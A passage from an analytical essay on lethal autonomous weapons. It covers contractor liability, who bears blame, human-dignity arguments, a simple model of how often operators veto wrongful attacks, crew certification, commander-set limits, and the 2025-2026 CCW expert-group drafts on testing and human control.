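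The Ninth Circuit gave three main reasons for the exception. First, Congress did not want fear of damages to make troops cautious in combat. Second, war has countless innocent victims, and it would make little sense to compensate only the few harmed by negligence. Third, few Americans would want to punish service members for acting to save their own lives. The first and third reasons fit a sailor under fire much better than an engineer who had years to find a fault in a display. Only the second applies equally to both, and it concerns fairness between victims rather than whether companies should be careful.

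The law on military contractors' liability shifted in April 2026, when the Supreme Court decided *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026). A soldier had sued a company that supplied services at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan. A subcontractor's Afghan employee, who was secretly working for the Taliban, had built a bomb there with tools he did not need for his job, and killed five people. The Army blamed the attack mainly on the company's lax supervision. A lower court dismissed the soldier's claim because it arose from combat activities under military command, but the justices revived it by six votes to three. They held that a contractor has a defence when the government ordered or authorised the conduct at issue, but not merely because that conduct took place in a war zone.

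Hencely did not involve a weapon, so it leaves open how much of Koohi still applies. A captain's decision to fire is plainly the military's own, but a hidden fault in software that no official had specified arguably isn't. A company sued over such a fault now has a weaker defence than it had in 1992. The three dissenting justices warned that contractors would defend themselves by blaming military decisions, demanding sensitive documents and cross-examining commanders. In a suit over an autonomous weapon, those documents might include its target list and known weaknesses, which the government would have good reason to keep secret.

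Cummings's word "indemnified" also conflates two kinds of protection. Indemnity is a promise by the government to cover a company's losses, which it can make for unusually dangerous work. Boyle and Koohi prevent the company from being liable at all. To do what she asks, Congress would have to end both protections, and perhaps also state that people killed in foreign wars may sue. The taxpayer might still bear much of the cost through higher contract prices. After Hencely, Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) reported that defence contractors were poised to rethink how they price contracts. The proposal still has some value as an incentive, since the company usually knows its software best. It would work better if Congress limited it to undisclosed faults that the company knew about or could have found with reasonable testing, because unlimited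 liability might persuade careful companies to leave the business.

### What a signature is worth

After the bus attack, the commander can say that he relied on the certificate, the officials that they relied on the test results, and the manufacturer that the government approved its design, and all of them may be telling the truth.

Many people had approved the Belgrade target, too. In April 2000 the CIA dismissed one mid-level officer over the embassy bombing and disciplined six other employees, including a senior official. Civil aviation has a regulator and far better records, but it has not done much better at punishing individuals. After the two 737 MAX crashes, Boeing paid large sums, but US prosecutors charged one employee, a former chief technical pilot, with deceiving the regulator. A jury acquitted him in 2022.

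Records help an investigator who is free to follow them. Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry into the Nimrod fire, could work out who had prepared, checked and accepted the faulty safety assessment, and he criticised ten people by name. He could do this because the assessment made specific claims that he could check against the aircraft. A certificate for the munition would need to be equally specific. It might state that the weapon attacks no more than 1 percent of civilian vehicles and is fit for searches of up to an hour on closed roads. Investigators would then question the testers and the company if the true figure turned out to be 5 percent, or the commander if the road had been open. If the certificate was accurate and the bus was one of the expected mistakes, the officials who accepted that error rate should have to defend it. The penalty for a bad defence would be political or professional,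 hardly ever criminal.

*Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)* (2025) suggests that collective responsibility could also help with the gap, since it would account for the many people who contribute to one attack. This describes the bus attack more accurately than putting all the blame on one person. But if 40 people in an office share responsibility equally, each has little reason to delay a doubtful weapon, so a collective approach still needs individuals with defined duties.

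### Blame for the person nearest the accident

Operator control faces a similar criticism. In a 2019 article, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest human operator in a highly automated system absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it, even if the operator had little control over what happened.

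One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators saw a light on their panel go out and believed that a valve had closed, but the light only showed whether the control system had told the valve to close. Another is the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Its speed sensors iced up over the Atlantic, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots who seldom flew by hand at that altitude stalled the aircraft, killing all 228 people aboard. The operators did make mistakes in both cases, but Elish objects that public accounts concentrated on those mistakes and paid less attention to the design that had made them likely.

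The operator with four screens is in the same position. She had the power to call off the dive, so an inquiry that asked only who could have stopped the munition would name her. It might never ask why the commander gave her four screens, or why the designers did not make the munition alert her to a new vehicle. Adding an operator so that someone is accountable can therefore make accountability worse, because everyone else can blame the operator.

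The military record only partly supports Elish. Central Command cleared the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, and nobody went to prison over the Black Hawks. Armed forces often protect their operators, partly because they need other people to volunteer for the job. The officer whom the CIA dismissed over Belgrade was part of the approval process, not an operator, so certification can have its own crumple zone, which might be a junior tester who signed the last form.

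Her argument therefore supports matching blame to what each person could do, but it does not show that forces should remove operators. In JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them*, Elliot Winter, a lecturer in international law, writes that the law on who bears responsibility has not caught up with the weapons, and that the safest option is always to keep them under an operator's direct control. He reaches this second conclusion too quickly, because such control mainly helps investigators decide whom to blame unless the operator has the time and information to use it.

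### The freedom not to fire

These arguments value human control because it either reduces wrongful deaths or leaves someone who can answer for them. In *Programmed to Obey*, the legal scholars Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) set both reasons aside. They assume for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons obey the law of war at least as well as soldiers do, and still object to the weapons.

The argument begins with an undisputed point of law, that soldiers may attack enemy fighters but are not obliged to. The illustration is a story that the philosopher Michael Walzer took from George Orwell's memoir of the Spanish Civil War. Orwell had in his sights a half-dressed enemy soldier who was running along the top of a trench, holding up his trousers with both hands. Shooting him would have been lawful, but Orwell did not shoot, partly because of the trousers. He had come to shoot at "Fascists",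 and this man was visibly a fellow creature.

The argument then runs as follows:

1. A soldier can always decline to use force that the law permits, for a good reason or for none.
2. This keeps the outcome open for both people. The soldier keeps some control over what he does, and his enemy can hope to live.
3. Human dignity includes having some control over one's own life, and believing that other people can make choices too.
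4. When a machine makes the final decision, that openness disappears, so something of value is lost even if the machine never breaks the law.

Shany and Shereshevsky add a practical worry. Armies now use only part of the force they are allowed to use, but weapons that attack every lawful target they find could use all of it, all the time. A commander can prevent some of this by launching fewer weapons, but has to decide how many to launch before anyone has seen the individual people they would attack.

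Some older objections to machine killing appeal to human dignity. One holds that a machine cannot understand the value of the life it takes. Peter Asaro argued that justice depends on human reason and cannot be delegated to an automated process. Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings, wrote that a person targeted by a machine becomes an object to destroy and cannot appeal to the enemy's humanity. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller doubts that these arguments distinguish machines from soldiers. He argues that people still decide to kill, because they program and deploy the machine, and that a gunner who fires at coordinates from headquarters knows no more about his victims than a programmer does. To the argument that soldiers can show compassion, Heller replies that they also feel anger and fear, and that the lives they spare out of mercy must be weighed against the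 civilians they murder.

Shany and Shereshevsky try to avoid this reply by relying on choice alone. In their view, compassion is welcome but unnecessary, and even a whim would be enough. But engineers could make a munition break off 1 lawful attack in 20 at random. The outcome would then be open and the enemy could hope, but hardly anyone would think that this restored his dignity. Shany and Shereshevsky would probably answer that a random number is not a choice. That is true, but it means that the open outcome was never what mattered. In Orwell's story, it seems to matter that he saw the man and responded to what he saw, which makes compassion part of the argument again, so Heller's objection still applies.

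They also set a very low standard for choice. They consider a soldier's formal ability to refuse sufficient, even if pressure or automation bias makes refusal unlikely, so they do not extend their objection to software that only recommends targets. By that standard, an officer who spends 20 seconds on each name from Lavender still has enough choice. Elish would expect that officer to take the blame. This objection to machine decisions supports having a person in the decision without requiring that the person have time or information.

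The argument that a soldier might show mercy also applies to some weapons much more than others. Mercy plays no part in shooting down an incoming missile. Most people attacking a radar site would not see its crew, whether they used a Harpy or an ordinary missile. The argument is strongest against weapons that hunt individual people at a range where a soldier could have seen them.

### Fewer errors or a human decision

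Cummings would reply that victims gain more from accuracy than from a human decision. She suggests that an autonomous missile might one day detect a child in the last seconds of an attack and divert to a less harmful place, which no pilot would have time to do. She also considers the harm to the people who fire, because she believes nobody who kills by accident ever fully recovers. The passengers on the bus would surely prefer the weapon least likely to hit them, whether a person or a machine controlled it.

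But the two sides have different victims in mind. Fewer errors protect civilians, while mercy mostly benefits enemy soldiers whom it is lawful to kill, so a weapon that makes fewer errors does not necessarily kill fewer people. Suppose that in 1,000 attacks, human crews wrongly kill 10 civilians and spare 20 soldiers they could lawfully have killed, while a machine wrongly kills 4 civilians and spares nobody. The machine kills 6 fewer civilians but 20 more soldiers. Many people would still choose the machine, because the civilians had a right not to be attacked and some of the spared soldiers would go on to kill others.

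Shany and Shereshevsky accept that their objection can be outweighed. If autonomous weapons dramatically outperformed people and considerably reduced suffering, using them might be justified, and the legal review of the weapon would be the natural place to make that case. They also concede that a machine able to imitate human restraint would weaken their argument, though they see few signs that states plan to build one. In effect, they require a larger improvement than Cummings does, because it has to make up for the loss of human choice.

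They don't claim that existing law clearly requires any of this. They would prefer a new rule for autonomous weapons, and until there is one they think human rights law offers more support than the law of war. In 2019 the UN Human Rights Committee, of which Shany was then a member, said that states should not develop autonomous weapons lacking human compassion and judgement unless it had been established that their use respected the right to life. But the committee did not settle the hard questions, and states rarely accept that human rights law governs their choice of targets in battle.

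Evidence could settle some of the disagreement. Enough trials can measure how many civilians a weapon and a crew would wrongly attack. The number of soldiers spared is much less certain. The US Army historian S. L. A. Marshall claimed after the Second World War that no more than a quarter of American riflemen in action had fired their weapons, but later historians doubted that he had ever collected the data, and fear would explain much of such a figure even if it were accurate. Armed forces could get better data today by using recordings of drone crews to find out how often crews declined a lawful strike, and why. If crews almost never did, the freedom that Shany and Shereshevsky want to protect would have little practical effect. Engineers could also test whether a weapon can follow rules of restraint, such as not firing on unarmed soldiers.

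No weapons test can show whether a soldier who dies in a lawful attack suffers a further wrong because no person chose to kill him. Anyone who believes he does has to decide how many additional civilian deaths they would accept to avoid that wrong. Shany and Shereshevsky agree that there is a limit but do not say what it is.

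## When testing can replace an operator and when it cannot

Anyone who weighs a human decision against extra civilian deaths needs to know how many wrongful attacks an operator actually prevents. A simple model gives an estimate. Let f be the share of a weapon's target choices that are wrongful, and v the share of those that the operator stops (the veto rate). The share of all choices that end in a wrongful engagement is then

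f × (1 − v)

If a weapon makes 1,000 choices and 2 percent are wrongful, an operator who vetoes half of the 20 wrongful choices lets 10 through. An operator who vetoes only 5 percent of them lets 19 through and makes almost no difference. If engineers halve the rate of wrongful choices to 1 percent and the operator still vetoes half of them, 5 get through.

### What a weapon must prove before it works alone

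Removing the operator sets v to zero. On error rates alone, tests can justify the removal only if the weapon makes no more mistakes without the operator than it made with the operator watching. For a starting f of 2 percent, the table gives the number of faultless trials needed to support the required error rate with 95 percent confidence.

| Operator's veto rate | Wrongful attacks per 1,000 choices | Highest acceptable error rate without the operator | Faultless trials needed |
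|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 1.9% | 157 |
| 50% | 10 | 1% | 299 |
| 90% | 2 | 0.2% | 1,497 |

The better an operator performs, the harder they are to replace. An army that overloads its operators makes them perform worse, which lowers the standard that their replacement has to meet.

The two quantities also affect each other. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Stockholm research institute SIPRI and the ICRC, cites research in which operators watched a system less carefully the more reliable they believed it was. If halving f lowers the veto rate from 50 to 25 percent, 7.5 wrongful attacks remain per 1,000 choices instead of 5. If the veto rate drops to zero, 10 remain, as many as before f was halved.

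The veto rate can fall even if the operator stays just as alert. Suppose 10 of the 20 wrongful choices are obvious, such as a dive at a bright yellow bus, and the operator stops all of these and none of the others. Testers will probably find the obvious errors first. Once engineers have fixed them, f has halved, but the operator can't catch any of the errors that are left, so 10 wrongful attacks remain. If the engineers had fixed the 10 subtle errors instead, the operator would have stopped the rest and no wrongful attacks would remain. Testers of a supervised weapon should therefore look hardest for the mistakes that operators miss.

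### What the formula leaves out

Operators also stop attacks that they should have allowed. Suppose an operator wrongly stops 1 percent of valid choices. With an f of 2 percent and a veto rate of 50 percent, she prevents 10 wrongful attacks and loses about 10 valid ones. If tests help engineers cut f to 0.2 percent, she prevents 1 wrongful attack and still loses about 10 valid ones. Whether that justifies removing her depends on how much a lost attack matters. A circling munition can usually try again, but a ship may not get a second chance. Boulanin and colleagues call the habit behind these mistaken vetoes under-trust, and say it generally develops when a system is known for false alarms or has a confusing display.

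The operator and the weapon may make the same errors because they rely on the same sensor data. If 12 of the 20 wrongful choices come from a radar return that would mislead anyone, even a perfectly alert operator can stop only 8, so v cannot exceed 40 percent. As one remedy, Amoroso and Tamburrini suggest in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?* that weapons carry both sensors from which software infers what an object is and sensors that extend what a person can see. An operator with a video picture can look for herself instead of relying on an icon. Even if the software uses the same camera, she may recognise an overturned bus that the software can't, though smoke would obscure the view for both.

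The formula also leaves out delay, and it gives a rate rather than a total. A weapon that no longer waits for an operator may attack far more often. If its rate of wrongful attacks falls from 1 percent to 0.5 percent but it makes 3,000 choices instead of 1,000, wrongful attacks rise from 10 to 15. The formula also counts a correctly chosen target as a success even if a bus is passing beside it.

### Certifying the crew with the weapon

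Testing the weapon alone cannot establish v, because v depends on the operators' training, their display, how many weapons they watch and how long they have been on duty. A force that measures f but guesses v doesn't know how many wrongful attacks to expect, so it has to certify the crew and the weapon together. The Patriot accidents, for example, came from what CNAS (2017) called "a complex mix of human and machine failures", which a test of the radar and a separate exam for the crew could each have missed.

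Testers have accepted that human-machine interaction should be tested, but they have been slower to test it. The Air Force Test Center includes early user involvement and human-machine interaction among its five principles for testing autonomy in aircraft. But in a 2021 briefing for the Pentagon's evaluators, Wojton, Vickers and colleagues wrote that human-machine teams had never undergone test and evaluation. They meant teams in which people and machines collaborate closely towards a shared goal, rather than a person simply using a machine, so the remark does not cover every trial with a crew. The Pentagon's 2024 testing manual includes the question of whether users notice unexpected behaviour in time. An evaluator could answer it by measuring the veto rate.

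The veto rate is hard to measure because wrongful choices are rare. If f is 2 percent, testers need about 5,000 choices to see 100 natural errors. They can plant errors instead, as airports do when they insert pictures of fake weapons into the X-ray images that baggage screeners check. But a crew that sees an error in every fifth choice will be more alert than one that sees an error in every fiftieth, so the measured veto rate will be too high. If the planted errors are as rare as real ones, testers again need about 5,000 choices to see 100 errors.

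At least most of those choices can be simulated. The operator looks at a screen either way, so a simulator can reproduce her job more faithfully than it can reproduce a street for the weapon's camera, though it can't reproduce her fear or lack of sleep. If crews stop 50 of 100 planted errors, their true veto rate is probably between 40 and 60 percent, but if they stop 10 of 20, the range widens to roughly 28 to 72 percent.

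Testers need to know why a crew's veto rate is low before they can fix the problem. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2022) lists three ways in which a controller's awareness fails: ignorance of the system, automation bias, and too little knowledge of the surroundings. A crew that misunderstands the weapon needs better instruction, while one that trusts it too much needs practice with cases in which the weapon is wrong. If the crew cannot see what is around the target, the army has to give them another sensor, because instruction will not help.

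The certificate would describe the people as well as the machine. It might state a veto rate of at least 50 percent for operators with six weeks' training, on two-hour watches, with one munition each. It would then not cover a commander who gave one operator four screens, as in the bus example. Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke, whose work Boulanin and colleagues cite, proposed that staffing robots safely takes one person for each vehicle, one for each payload, and a safety officer. If each warhead counts as a payload, four munitions would need nine people. Few armies would accept that for cheap munitions. But an army that prefers one operator should find out what she can stop while watching four screens. Boulanin and colleagues recommend testing this in trials with users while there is still time to change the design. Skills also fade without practice, so the crew's part of the certificate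 should expire sooner than the weapon's.

### Limits that a commander sets in advance

Testing lowers f and supervision raises v. Commanders can also restrict in advance what the weapon can do. Boulanin and colleagues list limits on the type of target, the area, the duration and the weapon's effects, and fail-safe mechanisms that shut the weapon down if it exceeds these limits. They also expect users to know how many munitions a weapon can deliver, and a commander can use that number to limit how many attacks it makes. They report that people can set such restrictions on every existing autonomous weapon.

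Such limits keep a weapon inside the conditions in which testers examined it. Suppose that they approved a vehicle-hunting munition against one model of tracked troop carrier, in open country and by daylight, where such carriers are fairly common. The commander can then choose settings to match:

- Target type: the munition attacks only that model, so the software does not have to judge shapes that nobody tested.
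- Area: a boundary two kilometres from the nearest town keeps it over open country.
- Duration: a 40-minute timer ends the search before dusk, and before the commander's information about traffic is out of date.
- Number of attacks: if scouts have counted ten carriers, a limit of four stops the hunt while carriers are still common. As the calculation with changing numbers of hostile vehicles showed, a weapon's own success makes its later attacks less reliable.

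The limit on attacks also still works if the test results were wrong. If f turns out to be 20 percent in that place instead of 2 percent, and nobody is supervising, four attacks will include 0.8 wrongful ones on average and never more than four.

Limiting the area where a weapon can operate does not keep civilians out of that area. Boulanin and colleagues therefore add controls on the environment, such as barriers, warnings and exclusion zones for ships and aircraft. They acknowledge that armies fenced and marked minefields to protect civilians, but that these measures ultimately failed and states banned anti-personnel mines in 1997.

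For these reasons they doubt that limits on the weapon alone can be enough, and they want human supervision in all but the most static and predictable settings. Their argument rests on existing practice, earlier research and a 2019 workshop where experts worked through fictional attacks on land, at sea and in the air. They did not measure how many wrongful attacks any limit prevents. The case for combining the three means is reasonable, but nobody can yet say how much shorter a search must be to make up for a weaker operator.

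### Three weapons

The right mixture of testing and operator control differs greatly between a ship's missile defence, a missile strike on a mapped building and a munition that searches for vehicles to attack near a town.

| | Ship's missile defence | Strike on a mapped building | Vehicle hunter near a town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest serious mistake | Firing at a friendly or civilian aircraft | Choosing the wrong building | Attacking a civilian vehicle |
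| Time for a person to check | Seconds | Days before launch, minutes during flight | Minutes |
| Most useful limits | Height, speed, direction, hours of automatic fire | One building, one time window | Vehicle model, area, duration, number of attacks |
| What testing can replace | Approval of each shot | The pilot | Very little |

The case for relying on testing is strongest for a ship defending itself against missiles. A missile that appears 12 kilometres away and travels at 300 metres a second arrives in 40 seconds. If four arrive together and an officer takes 10 seconds to approve each shot, she approves the last one as the missile hits. Her veto rate hardly matters, because she has no time to judge each shot well, and every valid shot she delays may lead to deaths. Boulanin and colleagues use a ship under attack by many missiles as their example of when people cannot supervise effectively,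 and they conclude that the weapon's settings and surroundings need stricter control to compensate.

The captain exercises that control before the attack. He can restrict automatic fire to objects flying low and fast towards the ship. This would spare most airliners, but the system would miss a missile that dives from above. Testers can measure both effects with target drones and recorded civilian flights. The captain still has to decide when to switch the system on and off, because test results from the open sea may not hold near a busy airport.

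In the strike on a building, planners have already chosen the target and the missile only has to reach it, so the missile is not strictly an autonomous weapon system. Suppose planners choose the wrong building in 5 strikes out of 1,000, and the missile hits the wrong place in 1 more. Better tests that cut the missile's errors by 90 percent would reduce the total from 6 to 5.1, while halving the planners' errors would reduce it to 3.5. Testing can therefore justify doing without a pilot, but the force gets more from a second team that locates the building without using the first team's coordinates. The force should also keep someone who can act on late doubts like those about the Belgrade target.

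The vehicle hunter is the least suited to working without an operator. Its error rate is the hardest to establish, because a town contains many kinds of vehicle and the traffic changes by the hour. An operator can also contribute more here than on the ship, because the munition can circle for another half minute while she looks at the video, and a delay rarely does much harm.

The operator's control lasts only as long as the radio link. Suppose that 2 percent of the munition's target choices are wrongful, that she stops 80 percent of those when the link works, and that jamming cuts the link in 30 percent of cases. If the munition attacks anyway when it loses contact, 8.8 wrongful attacks remain per 1,000 choices. If it breaks off, 2.8 remain, but the army also loses 30 percent of its valid attacks, and the enemy learns that jamming works. Commanders will therefore be tempted to let the munition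 attack without contact. Testing can show how many more wrongful attacks this would cause, and tight limits on area and time can reduce that number, but near a town neither is a good substitute for an operator who can see the road.

Britain's Royal Air Force faced a similar choice with Brimstone, an anti-armour missile. The first version only worked by searching for vehicles on its own. This did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so in 2007 the air force issued an urgent requirement for a modified version that lets a person select the target with a laser.

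### Control that varies with the weapon

If the best mixture varies this much, a single rule for all weapons will be too strict for some and too lax for others. Amoroso and Tamburrini make this their starting point. They criticise the Dutch government for locating human control in the planning of an attack, which may be enough for a known building but not for targets that turn up later. They also reject rules that would demand the same close control over every weapon, since these could ban missile defences whose lawfulness nobody had disputed. Adapting a scale by the roboticist Noel Sharkey, they distinguish five levels of control:

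1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects the target and a person must approve it.
4. A program selects and attacks, while a person supervises and can override it.
5. A program selects and attacks on the basis of goals set at activation, with no further human involvement.

Levels 1 and 2 would be the default. States could permit less control only by international agreement, through rules that specify what the weapon is for, where a force may use it and how it works. Level 4 might be acceptable for defending occupied sites and vehicles, as Iron Dome does. Level 3 might be enough for a strike on a known building, because people chose the building during planning and someone only has to confirm that nothing relevant has changed. The vehicle hunter would stay at level 1 or 2 because it loiters near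 civilians. Level 5 would never count as meaningful human control, which would rule out Harpy as it normally works.

These levels specify who acts but not how well that person must perform. An officer who approves each target after 20 seconds satisfies level 3, even if he almost never vetoes one. Boulanin and colleagues warn that when people rubber-stamp a machine's choices, a supposedly remote-controlled system may in effect be an autonomous weapon. A higher level of control also doesn't always mean fewer mistakes, because an exhausted operator who picks every target herself may do worse than a well-tested weapon. Amoroso and Tamburrini could reply that preventing errors is only one of their three reasons for human control. They also want someone to be accountable for the attack and a moral agent to decide on it. Still, a minimum veto rate would make it harder to satisfy their levels with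 approvals that are only a formality.

The main objection to Amoroso and Tamburrini's scheme is political. Flexible rules can lead to weak ones, because each army can describe its own weapon as the exceptional case. An army could call a munition that hunts tanks near a town "defensive" if the tanks are heading for the town. The United States told the Geneva talks in 2018 that no "fixed, one-size-fits-all level of human judgment" should apply to every context. Amoroso and Tamburrini quote that sentence and agree that control should vary, but without a strict default the same idea lets every government set its own level.

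Their default of applying the stricter rule in unclear cases is a good answer to this, at least in principle, because an army that wants less control gains nothing from a vague category. But governments have to accept the default first, and those with advanced weapons have little reason to let rivals decide which exceptions they may have. Amoroso and Tamburrini hope that negotiated exceptions for systems such as Iron Dome would reduce this resistance. The exceptions might do so, but each one would also give the next manufacturer a precedent to cite.

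An exception with numerical limits would be harder to stretch than one for "defensive" weapons. For example, a rule could permit level 4 only below a stated f, for searches of no more than ten minutes and with no more than two attacks. Amoroso and Tamburrini also want states to accept transparency and verification, but a state would then have to show its rivals how often its weapon fails and under what conditions, and they could use that information to defeat it. Verification would also be difficult for a weapon such as the Kargu-2, whose maker advertised both manual and autonomous modes, because an operator could move it from level 3 to level 5 by changing a setting.

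## How governments have combined testing and control

Amoroso and Tamburrini's exceptions for particular weapons would need an international agreement. Governments have discussed rules for autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). This 1980 treaty restricts weapons that injure excessively or strike indiscriminately, and its members add a protocol for each kind of weapon, such as the 1996 protocol on mines. They have no protocol on autonomous weapons yet, but in September 2026 they agreed on a set of elements for a future agreement. Earlier drafts of those elements show how they rank testing and human control.

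### Decisions by consensus

Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* explains that the convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so one government can block a decision. A government that dislikes a sentence in a draft can keep objecting until the chair removes it. An agreed text therefore contains only what no government refused, which may be much less than most of them want.

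Campaigners blame this rule for years of stalemate. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, the group's Verity Coyle accused some states of "weaponizing" consensus. The best argument for the rule is that it keeps the United States, Russia, China and India in the talks. South Africa wants a treaty but still warned in September against moving the subject elsewhere, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. (This is a transcript of a preparatory meeting. Speech-recognition software produced it, as it did the other UN transcripts from these talks, and none of them is an official record.)

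The history of mines supports both sides. In 1997, governments that found the 1996 protocol too weak negotiated a ban on anti-personnel mines outside the convention. Most states joined the ban, but the United States, Russia and China did not.

### Australia's system of control

*Australia's System of Control and Applications for Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a 2019 paper listed in Digital Watch's *UN GGE on LAWS*, proposed spreading control across a weapon's whole life, not just the moment of attack. This approach avoids a choice between testing and operator control. Another paper at the same meeting of the UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons took a narrower view, in which the person who plans the operation decides whether and how to use the weapon. That view does not require an operator.

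The Opinio Juris blog post *Bridging the Legal Gap Between Principles and Standards in Military AI* (2024), which examines Australia's approach, argues that military AI policy generally lacks a middle layer between principles and practice. This layer would set out the structure in which the principles apply and a legal standard that can be measured with performance figures. Suppose an army accepts the principle of human control, and its trials show that crews stop 50 percent of a weapon's wrongful target choices. Without the middle layer, the testers have no standard for judging whether 50 percent is enough.

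Spreading control across many stages also makes it harder to notice when there is too little of it. An army can justify giving one operator four screens by pointing to its thorough test programme, or justify limited testing by pointing to its operators. A system of control prevents this only if each stage must meet a minimum standard, however strong the other stages are.

### The draft of December 2025

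In 2023 the convention's members asked a group of governmental experts (GGE) to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the instrument would be a treaty. The group met for 30 days over three years. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept a "rolling text" that he revised as positions changed. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, contains wording on which the group had provisionally reached consensus, though no part was final until the whole text was.

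Under this draft, "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to ensure that the use and effects of autonomous weapons comply with international law. According to a later list, states "should" test and evaluate these weapons, "including realistic simulations", so that the chain of command and the operators understand what the weapons can do, where they fail and what effects to expect. The list also includes legal review.

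Human control thus ranks above testing. It is a condition of lawful use, while testing is a recommended way of helping people to meet that condition. A state could not offer excellent test results in place of human control, so the draft is incompatible with the strongest reading of Cummings's proposal, in which certification replaces control. But the draft does not require an operator either. States should ensure control through measures such as these:

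- A responsible chain of command, in which a person assesses the legal obligations.
- Limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks.
- No significant change to the mission's parameters by the weapon itself without human intervention.
- A means of deactivating the weapon in time, "and/or" a mechanism by which it destroys or disables itself.
- Use only within a defined perimeter and against military objects.

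A commander could arguably take all of these measures with a munition that nobody can watch or recall. He could confine it to a stretch of desert for an hour, allow it a single attack and rely on its self-destruct mechanism. Whether this is enough depends on the meaning of "context-appropriate", which the draft leaves open. The draft does not use the word "meaningful", which campaigners have applied to human control since 2013.

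The gap between control and testing is also smaller than it looks, because the draft lists the measures for achieving control only as things that states "should" do. It also prohibits using an autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires. An army can hardly anticipate the effects of a sensor-guided weapon it has never tested, so this prohibition makes some testing close to compulsory. But the draft sets no error rate, number of trials or standard for a test range, so a government could claim to have anticipated a weapon's effects on very little evidence.

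The verb "should" is odd for legal review, which is already a treaty duty for most states. The list introduces its measures as "in addition to" states' legal obligations, but a careless reader could still mistake the duty for advice. The weak verb may be a result of consensus. Some of the convention's members, including the United States and Türkiye, have not joined Additional Protocol I, so they could not easily accept wording that treated the duty as binding on everyone.

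### What makes a simulation good enough

The text kept changing until the last night of the final session, which ran from 31 August to 4 September. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists another rolling text of 5 June and draft reports of 7 July and 3 September. On 2 September, delegates argued over the word "realistic", which the chair had dropped from the sentence about simulations and several governments wanted back, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

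Mexico argued that tests had to reflect the unpredictability of real combat because the systems have cognitive limits and their algorithms may be biased. Australia said that realistic simulations would give forces confidence in a weapon and help them judge whether they could use it lawfully. Ukraine took the strongest position, calling evaluation based on realistic simulations "pivotal" and saying that the simulations must reproduce the actual circumstances of use.

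Britain questioned whether simulations were needed every time. It proposed that states test weapons, "including, when necessary, within simulations", because states might be able to establish a weapon's performance by other means. Spain would have been content with just a reference to testing and evaluation.

Britain's argument has some merit. If an army can fly its seeker past real radars, simulating the same flights may add little, and requiring a simulation could encourage the army to replace good trials with a cheap model. But the state that wants the weapon would decide when simulation was necessary. If it was in a hurry, it could skip simulation in cases that are too dangerous or too rare to stage, which is where simulation is most useful.

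"Realistic" would not have solved much on its own, because a simulated port can look convincing and still leave out the ships' navigation radars. "Representative" was a better word. Mexico thanked the ICRC for its contribution and said it could accept a reference to representativeness, and Singapore and Panama supported the ICRC's proposed wording for the paragraph. Utrecht University, also speaking for the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security, suggested tests in "representative and anticipated" operational environments. It worried that, because the chair had also removed the word "variable", a state could test a weapon in a few settings unlike those where it would fight.

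Testers can check whether a test is representative more easily than whether it is realistic. They can list the vehicles, weather and radio signals where the army expects to fight, then count how many appeared in the trials. Even a perfect simulation of a desert would fail that check if the army planned to use the weapon in a port.

In its comments on an earlier draft, the campaign Stop Killer Robots had cautioned against testing based on "realistic simulations", but it did not dismiss testing altogether. It argued that any treaty should legally require measures to prevent harm, and that an adequate understanding of a weapon's effects in the context of use is a key part of meaningful human control. Forces get much of that understanding from tests. The campaign's position here is close to that of Horowitz and Scharre, who made well-tested design one component of human control, though they draw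 very different conclusions about how much the law should restrict.

### Predictable, reliable, explainable, traceable

A paragraph in the summer drafts used several technical terms for what testers and engineers should be able to show. A weapon is predictable if people can foresee what it will do in given conditions, and reliable if it performs consistently. It is explainable if they can find out why it produced a particular output. Britain told the delegates that a weapon is traceable if people can reconstruct the data and logic behind that output, and that traceability in this sense does not mean finding the person to hold accountable.

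Spain called predictability, explainability and traceability cornerstones of compliance with the law of war. Ukraine considered predictability and reliability "ordinary common sense", because any responsible user of a weapon wants both. The difficulty was in setting a standard, and Singapore noted that several delegations, including the United Arab Emirates, kept asking how predictable or reliable a weapon had to be. France and Australia proposed adding "adequately" or "sufficiently" to the text. Britain wanted to keep explainability but drop traceability, which it considered closely related.

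Utrecht University argued that predictability already follows from existing duties, because nobody can weigh civilian harm against military advantage without foreseeing the harm. The group could therefore put the substance of each term into other paragraphs without relying on the labels. For traceability, the university proposed that states keep records, such as operational logs, so they could later review how a weapon had functioned. This was the most practical suggestion in the debate, at least for learning from weapons in service.

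The adopted report no longer refers to predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), which names Russia and the United States among the states that weakened the text. The loss is easy to exaggerate, because "adequately predictable" is no more precise than the Pentagon's "sufficient confidence". Still, an agreed list would have given a reviewer in any member state four questions to ask the engineers, and a reason to delay approval if they could not answer.

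### The report of 4 September

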